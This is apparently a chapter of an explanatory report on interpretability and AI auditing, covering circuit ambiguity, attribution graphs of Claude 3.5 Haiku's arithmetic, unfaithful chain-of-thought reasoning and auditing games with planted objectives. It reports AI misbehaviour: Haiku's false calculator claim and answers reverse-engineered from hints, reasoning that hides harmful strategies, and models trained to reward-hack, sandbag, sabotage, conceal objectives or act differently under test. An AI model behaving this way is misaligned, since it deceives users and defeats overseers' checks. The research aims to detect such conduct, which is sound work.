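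For example, the inputs 1 and 1 fail the "not both" check, so the network answers 0. The inputs 1 and 0 pass it. If the researcher copies the neuron's activity from the run on 1 and 0 into the run on 1 and 1, both checks should succeed and the answer should change to 1. The four possible inputs give 16 combinations of original and inserted input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these combinations for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The mapping is perfect if the answers match on all 16 combinations for every step of the algorithm.

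### More than 45,000 explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one XOR network. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. They then tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect mappings, counting only those that could not be simplified. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test could not show which one the network used.

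In their detailed results for another XOR network of the same size, one circuit had 24 interpretations. In half of them, one neuron checks that the inputs are "not both 1" and its neighbour checks that "neither is 1". In the other half, the two neurons swap roles. They can swap because each neuron has three levels of activity, depending on how many of the inputs are 1. A researcher who reduces these levels to 0 and 1 can draw the line in either of two places, and each gives a different logical operation.

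Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from describing the network only in terms of logic gates. If the researcher could say that both neurons count the inputs, this disagreement would disappear. The total also includes some explanations that are hard to tell apart, such as two algorithms that fit the second network and use the same neurons for the same checks, but with yes and no reversed. But these objections do not explain the 85 circuits, which are different sets of parts that each reproduce the network's behaviour.

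Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As network size increased, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The number of interpretations is an underestimate, because the larger searches covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect mapping.

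Training a network on more logical operations at once reduced the counts, up to about four operations. This gives some reason to hope that a model with many tasks allows fewer alternative explanations, but the counts stayed well above one.

To test a larger network, the researchers trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a narrow final part with three neurons per layer. They could not search the whole network, so they searched the final part and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any perfect circuit in the earlier part could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuits of this kind or at least 3,209. The experiment shows that the problem persists with realistic data, but it gives less evidence about scale because the part they searched is about the same size as the XOR network.

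### Whether one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the network, and several explanations can do that equally well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic interpretability, which aims at useful safety measures, as a separate line of research from ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a model completely.

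The pragmatic view can accept an explanation that misdescribes how a network usually works, as a dispute about interchange interventions shows. As Méloux and colleagues recount the dispute, Makelov and colleagues warned that inserting activity into a network can switch on a normally dormant pathway. The output then changes as predicted, even though the explanation does not match the network's usual behavior. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network.

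That reply is convincing for XOR, which has only four inputs, so anyone can check every prediction. It is weaker when people use an explanation to predict untested cases, such as the lender's applicant with two missed payments. It is also weaker when a developer wants to remove a behaviour, since deleting one circuit may leave another that produces the same result.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network has one true internal explanation. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an explanation give the right outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires its steps to match the network's activity at each layer. This stricter standard would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits, because deleting parts of a network changes the activity in the remaining parts,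 but it would not obviously rule out the 159 mappings, which describe the intact network.

Méloux and colleagues consider several stricter criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's internal states, with experiments to justify any omissions. Nanda and colleagues came fairly close to this when they replaced most of the neurons with formulas and removed the rest of the activity from the scores.

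Interchange interventions also need limits on how researchers match an algorithm to a network. The mapping can be as simple as one neuron for each step, or it can be a complicated function of many neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any function is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network can be mapped perfectly onto every algorithm. They confirmed this with untrained language models that had random weights. These models could not complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Anna", but their mappings reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on the task.

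Most researchers avoid this result by allowing only linear mappings, which use weighted sums of the neurons' activity. This assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always do so. Sutter and colleagues also found that perfect mappings could be simpler for models that had trained for longer, so a report of high accuracy is more informative if it also states how complicated the mapping was.

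### The same problem in language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would. Several 2026 studies looked for the problem in real, mostly small language models.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for a circuit that performs the same sentence-completion task. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each completes every test sentence correctly with the rest of the model switched off. Yet when the researchers switched off only the first circuit, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, although all but 96 of the second circuit's connections were still running. Either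 the shared connections are very important or the rest of the model interferes. A circuit that works in isolation may therefore not be enough to do the task inside the full model.

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but a researcher can check every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. To answer one question correctly with "Scar", a model first had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the answer to "Simba". In one model, copying four of the 12 was enough. Across three models, copying the full group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

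Yavuz also found that setting neurons to zero, a common type of ablation, is a flawed test of whether they store particular facts. Zeroing 12 neurons made a model 27 per cent less sure of countries' capitals, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But almost nothing changed when Yavuz replaced the first 12 neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions. These neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, and there was no sign that they held information about any particular city.

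Different circuits may be samples of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a task that involved copying a sequence of words, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked on common words and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks to use two separate mechanisms and confirmed that their tests could distinguish the two.

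Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring result with GPT-2 and the sentence-completion task. Mahale asked whether a developer could use circuits in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. This documentation must describe "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale searched for circuits using different combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. When the circuits were of equal size and the statements named only the layers responsible, the statements still differed 27 per cent of the time.

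These circuits did not seem interchangeable. They scored 0.015 on a measure of how well their functions agreed, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mahale's result does not necessarily contradict that of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed the words but kept the same search method. Mahale changed the method, including how it removed parts of the model and how it scored the results. Each study covers only one or two tasks, so neither is enough to establish how often different circuits share a mechanism.

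Mahale proposes letting a developer file a circuit-based statement only if a large majority of reasonable settings lead to it, with a minimum threshold of 80 per cent. For GPT-2, 41 per cent of settings led to the most common statement, which attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers. Another 28 per cent led to the next most common, which attributed it to the late layers. Under current practice, a developer could choose settings that support either statement and defend them as standard.

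## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, and how it says it does

Unlike the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which could only add, Claude 3.5 Haiku does many other things with text. It is a small commercial language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how it calculates 36 + 59. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95. It described the carrying method taught in schools, which is not the method they had traced.

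### How researchers draw an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to turn one prompt into one token of output. Neurons are poor units for this diagram because most of them take part in many unrelated tasks. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a more readable replacement for the neurons. It consists of features, artificial neurons that are inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. Haiku's replacement has 30 million features, and on average about 235 of them are active on a token. Training made the sum of two quantities as small as possible:

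error in reproducing the neurons' output + λ × penalty for active features

Researchers usually name a feature by reading texts that activate it. For addition, they could be more exact by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through the model and plotting where each feature was active. A feature for sums of about 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on last digits as a regular grid.

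The replacement makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also copy the way the real model's attention moves information between tokens, and hold it fixed. The output then matches Haiku's exactly on that prompt, and the link between two features is a simple product:

influence of feature s on feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

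A short prompt can produce millions of links. A program removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The researchers group similar features by hand.

The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers test it by changing features in Haiku itself. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features for California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

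### Two paths to 95

Haiku works out the approximate size of the sum and its last digit separately. On the first path, a feature for adding a number near 57 activates a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and both paths raise its score. Another path, of medium precision, helps narrow down the size.

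Lindsey and colleagues compare the feature for 6 and 9 to an entry in the addition table that people memorise. The model needs such an intermediate step for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up a contribution from each number, g(a) + h(b), and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Whatever the contributions are,

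[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If both brackets on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too. The feature would then respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Haiku avoids this by first detecting particular combinations and then joining those that give the same result.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by reversing features, setting them to the negative of their normal activity. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the estimate of size mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the same logic would have given 92. The experiments are good evidence that the paths are separate, but not that anyone can predict exactly what Haiku will do when one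 is damaged.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sums, such as a list of academic references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku predicted the year of publication, 1995, in effect by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Testing Haiku only on arithmetic questions would not have shown that its citations depend on the same mechanism.

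### Haiku's explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1, then added the tens". They also traced how Haiku produced the sum in this longer prompt and found the same features as before.

The explanation is partly right, since Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9. But it leaves out the estimate of size and includes a carrying step that the researchers did not find. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide, so its explanation need not match its method.

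Haiku may still do some carrying that the graph missed, and other models seem to keep track of carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied language models adding several numbers and found that their internal activity for a given digit falls into separate groups according to the carry from the previous column.

A model can keep track of carries without following the school method. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on long sums and found that two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The models either shifted one of the numbers out of line or carried wrongly where the digits in a column added up to 9 or 10. A person who carries on paper has no special difficulty with 9 and 10, but someone who estimates whether to carry would. We can't tell from wrong answers alone which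 mechanism produced them, but a user who believed an explanation like Haiku's would not expect this pattern.

### Addition by rotation in other models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three openly available models on the same 10,000 sums. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. All three place numbers on circles, like the small networks in the previous section, and also along a line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spring. The models represent a number a mainly by nine quantities: a itself, and

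cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the circle for T = 10, adding 1 moves a number a tenth of a turn, so numbers with the same last digit share a position. The model adds two numbers by adding their positions on each circle, as the Clock mechanism does.

| Circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Total without full turns | What the total gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The sum is odd |
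| T = 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It ends in 95 |

The line separates 95 from 195.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, inserted internal activity for the right one, and measured how much the score for the right answer rose. It rose by 8.34 with the model's real activity, 7.21 with the nine quantities of the helix, and 6.13 with nine quantities chosen by a standard data-compression method. They also found which layers build the helix for the sum and which turn it into an answer, but they could not isolate how the model combines the helices for the two numbers into one. The evidence for the Clock was weaker in Llama, the most accurate of the three models.

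The circle for T = 10 does the same job as Haiku's last-digit path, while the line and the largest circle carry information about size. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary because they started from the steps a model takes, while Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how it stores numbers. Some of Haiku's features do not fit on circles, including one for answers that begin with 9. The two studies also used different models. As with the small networks, more than one explanation might pass the same tests.

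### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Much of Haiku's computation remains unexplained. Its replacement has a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues also built a replacement for a smaller model, and without error nodes it chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. When they gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why Haiku refused.

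Fixing the attention in advance hides other steps. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked what year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer to the position of option B but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words. The result applies only to the prompt studied. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit that used this method and found nothing wrong would be weak evidence that a model was safe.

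Work from 2026 has reduced some of these problems. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the model's own neurons, which removed the need for a separately trained replacement. They used a better method to score each neuron's influence and found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted for nearly all of its ability to match verbs to singular and plural subjects. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling that Lindsey and colleagues did by hand, and tests the result on questions like the one about Dallas.

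*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) extends the graphs to longer texts. The test used a 12-paragraph set of instructions and eight questions, each written to depend on one of the paragraphs. The relevant paragraph's share of influence rose for every question. In each of these tests, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, the researchers knew roughly what they should find.

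### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce each step from the text so far, including the earlier steps, so the reasoning can affect the answer.

Haiku's written account of its work is only sometimes accurate. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Haiku wrote that it was finding the square root of 64, and it was. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator. It had none, and the graph of its internal steps showed no sign of a calculation. In another version of the problem, Haiku had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the prompt mentioned that a person had got 4. Haiku worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8, because 5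 × 0.8 = 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku changed its written steps to reach the new one.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen measured how often reasoning models leave this kind of influence out of their written reasoning. They added a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". Models usually chose the suggested answer, and would often have chosen a different one without the hint. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

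These rates depend heavily on the test. Barez and colleagues also cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks special training in reasoning, did so 7 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared models whose weights are public and found a gap of 50 percentage points between them. The hints these models acknowledged most often were two kinds that involved breaking rules, at 77.7 and 79.4 per cent.

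Barez and colleagues set four conditions for treating written reasoning as a faithful explanation. Each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning must include every important cause and be sound. They then examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found 217 with a method or safety argument that assumes the written reasoning reflects the model's computation and would fail if it did not. The share was 14 of 35 papers in medicine, 14 of 37 on autonomous robots and vehicles, and 3 of 13 in law and finance.

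The last of these figures is too small to support a comparison between fields. A language model, GPT-4o, did most of the sorting using extracts from each paper, though the researchers made further checks on the high-stakes fields. The survey covers research papers, so it does not measure how often hospitals or courts rely on such reasoning.

### The case for reading it anyway

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as false ones. Any short text must omit most of what happens inside a model. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When they let models produce more reasoning, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written steps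 without appearing in them, so those steps can be part of what causes the answer.

The research organisation METR makes a more practical argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It treats a model's written reasoning as a scratchpad for long or complicated tasks, and its experiments suggest that the scratchpad might hold enough information for developers to monitor the model. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so it can describe its method wrongly and still get the right answer. But when a model cannot do a task without notes, those notes have to contain some of the reasoning it uses.

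Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for monitoring and often necessary for hard tasks, but they add that developers can make it unreliable. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, models whose training penalised suspicious reasoning learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still pursuing harmful strategies.

How much an omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know. Someone watching for a planned cyberattack may need only one sentence that reveals the plan. But a person turned down by a model needs to know about any improper influence on the decision, so an accurate explanation that omits that influence is of little use.

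### A model's reports of what it knows

Some statements that models make about themselves do have an identifiable mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and are suppressed by features for familiar names. Haiku therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but says it does not know which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Haiku replied that Batkin plays chess.

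This mechanism tracks whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether Haiku can answer correctly. In one case it treated a researcher's name as familiar, and Haiku made up a paper by that person. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, and they expect that more advanced models may have more sophisticated versions. Even an accurate sense of what it knows would not give a model access to how it reached a particular decision, as the addition example shows.

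### Asking a model why it rejected an applicant

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications, as some hiring software does. The model rejects an applicant and, when asked why, writes that the applicant had too little experience. People give reasons like this for rejecting applicants, so the model could produce it whether or not experience affected the decision. The evidence for this concern comes from arithmetic and test questions. Hiring decisions might be different, but an employer has no reason to assume they are.

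The employer can test the explanation by increasing the experience listed in the application and resubmitting it several times, because a language model's answers can vary. If the result stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong. If the applicant now passes, experience matters, but so might a proxy such as the applicant's district or name. The employer can test for this by varying those details in the same way across many applications. These tests require only queries to the model, if the employer has kept the original prompt and can still use the same version.

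The employer should keep any reasoning the model wrote before its decision, because that reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation. If the model wrote that the applicant's age counted against them, that would justify an investigation. Finding no such sentence would show much less, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to mention about three-quarters of the hints in Anthropic's test. An attribution graph might reveal more, but an employer that rents a commercial model does not normally have the access to its internals needed to draw one.

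Human managers also invent reasons after the fact. Barez and colleagues argue that in important matters, others can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence, but users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. An employer that has not tested the model's explanation has no grounds for telling the applicant that it was the reason for the rejection.

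## Audits of a model with a planted objective, and what developers publish

The employer in the previous section knew what to test because the model's output included a reason for its decision. An auditor looking for unwanted behaviour in a new language model usually doesn't know what to test. If the audit finds nothing, the model may have no unwanted behaviour, or the auditor may have missed it. Researchers measure how often auditors miss such behaviour by running auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden objective or habit into a model and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

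Several recent tests build on a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues organised in 2025, in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring used during training instead of doing what the developer wants. Marks and colleagues had also trained the model to conceal the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

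A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the planted objective. Expert auditors are also scarce, and four results are too few to show which methods work. Later researchers have therefore used AI agents, which can repeat the same game any number of times without remembering earlier attempts.

### What an AI auditor gained from weights and training data

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won the 2025 game in 13 per cent of attempts. It often settled on an early idea and stopped looking for others, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent.

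The interpretability tools, which need the model's weights, and the training-data search were both key to winning. An interpretability tool provides clues. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent used one to find signs that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Searching the training data can be more direct. Researchers sometimes plant a behaviour by training the model on documents that describe it, and an auditor who can search those documents may simply read the answer, but there may be no such description of a behaviour that nobody planted.

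Anthropic also built an agent that writes tests for a behaviour the researchers specify. In 88 per cent of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

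Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether results like these depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had displayed it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, four for each behaviour.

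The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and the table gives some of the average success rates.

| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
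| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many prompts with the start of the answer filled in | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. They worked because a second language model wrote a large and varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. These techniques also require more control over the model's input than a customer gets in a chat window, so "black-box access" can mean quite different things.

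One of these tools helped the agent discover that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that use the weights helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, much like those in its training conversations. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found that it favoured Anthropic researchers.

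Access to the weights helped less. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five tools that read or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by three or four percentage points. Steering a model towards honesty, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, hindered the audits because models reported faults they did not have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

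Sometimes the agent had the internal evidence but could not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. A tool that breaks internal activity into readable features, like those in the graphs of Haiku's addition, found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never guessed the behaviour.

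This shows that a developer can give an auditor the weights without making the audit much better. It doesn't show that weights are of little use to auditors, because Haiku 4.5 is not a strong investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better use of the tools would improve the results. How the researchers had trained the model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

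### Models trained to fool the auditor

Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on these tests, could be released to the public with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could catch this. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, prepared two models that underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three that did not. The team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

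The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. The sandbagging models were hard to catch from their answers because they had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. The probes detected deception in one sandbagging model, but the double negatives also triggered false alarms.

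In a second round, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full ability. The auditors now caught the model they had missed, but they still got only two of the five right, slightly worse than chance. The extra training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before testing them, whether or not they suspect sandbagging, because the training removes the problem without anyone having to detect it.

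Auditors do much better against a model that does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested a lighter version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher with a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results, and identified all five correctly.

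The agent's own reports and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the other two in individual transcripts, including some in which a model stated its intention to sabotage Anthropic. Those flags did not stand out in the average scores because the harmless models in this experiment also misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A developer that publishes only average scores could unintentionally leave out similar evidence.

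### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

A game's success rate makes it possible to work out what a clean result is worth. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a certain bad behaviour, and d the chance that the audit finds the behaviour if it is there. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then

chance of the behaviour after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20 per cent. If d is 22.2 per cent, the average for Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest models, a clean audit lowers the chance only to about 16 per cent. If d is 86.6 per cent, the rate for their best tool on their easiest models, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Real audits also raise false alarms, as the sandbagging game showed. Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment could not measure how often their agent would flag a clean model, because the agent always had to make ten guesses.

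The larger difficulty is that nobody knows d for a behaviour that no one planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a behaviour through brief extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that develops over the whole of training may be more spread out and harder to find. Traces of the extra training exposed the model that invented Anthropic employees, and an unplanted habit might leave no such traces. An auditor in a game also knows what kind of problem to expect. The researcher in Anthropic's test was looking for sabotage, whereas a real auditor has to consider everything that might be wrong.

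Planted behaviour can also be harder to find than natural behaviour. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to defeat auditors, and they note that a model that reasons its way to sandbagging might reveal the plan in its chain of thought. Success rates in auditing games could therefore be higher or lower than they would be for real models, and no one yet knows which.

Some evidence on unplanted behaviour comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Their idea is that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. The auditor fine-tunes the model on open examples of the suspected behaviour but lets only a small, random share of the adjustable weights change. The auditor then compares the result with unrestricted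 fine-tuning:

R = behaviour after fine-tuning a share of the weights / behaviour after fine-tuning all of them

A high R suggests that the model already had the tendency, provided that R is low for other models or for unrelated behaviours. The share must be large enough for the model to learn something, but small enough that not every model learns the behaviour.

Kane and colleagues planted five behaviours that appeared only when a model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Under ten kinds of prompting attack, the models showed these behaviours no more often than clean models did. Fine-tuning 5 per cent of the weights distinguished the planted models from the clean ones for all five behaviours. The researchers then tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5 per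 cent of the weights fine-tuned, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had failed to draw out of the model. Similarly, Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to express distress openly when 5 per cent of its weights were fine-tuned, but needed at least 25 per cent to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

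An auditor using this method does not need to know what triggers a behaviour, which is often the hardest thing to guess. But the auditor still has to suspect the behaviour and write examples of it. Other researchers had already reported both unplanted tendencies. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Their results and Taylor and colleagues' both support letting auditors train the model, an option that arguments about audits tend to overlook. Training revealed things that prompting had missed, and a developer can allow it without handing over the weights. Some companies already let customers fine-tune models over the internet, and Kane and colleagues suggest adapting those services for audits.

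More testing does not help much if a model behaves well because it recognises a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that a lack of observed failures is then not strong evidence. It proposes that auditors use probes to check whether a model's internal activity distinguishes tests from real use. If it does, the model could behave differently in the two settings, even if nobody has seen it do so.

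### What OpenAI's system card reports

Most of what the public knows about such tests comes from system cards, the technical reports that developers publish about their models' abilities, safety tests and limitations. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026. Its evidence on alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developer intends, comes from watching what the model does and reading its chain of thought.

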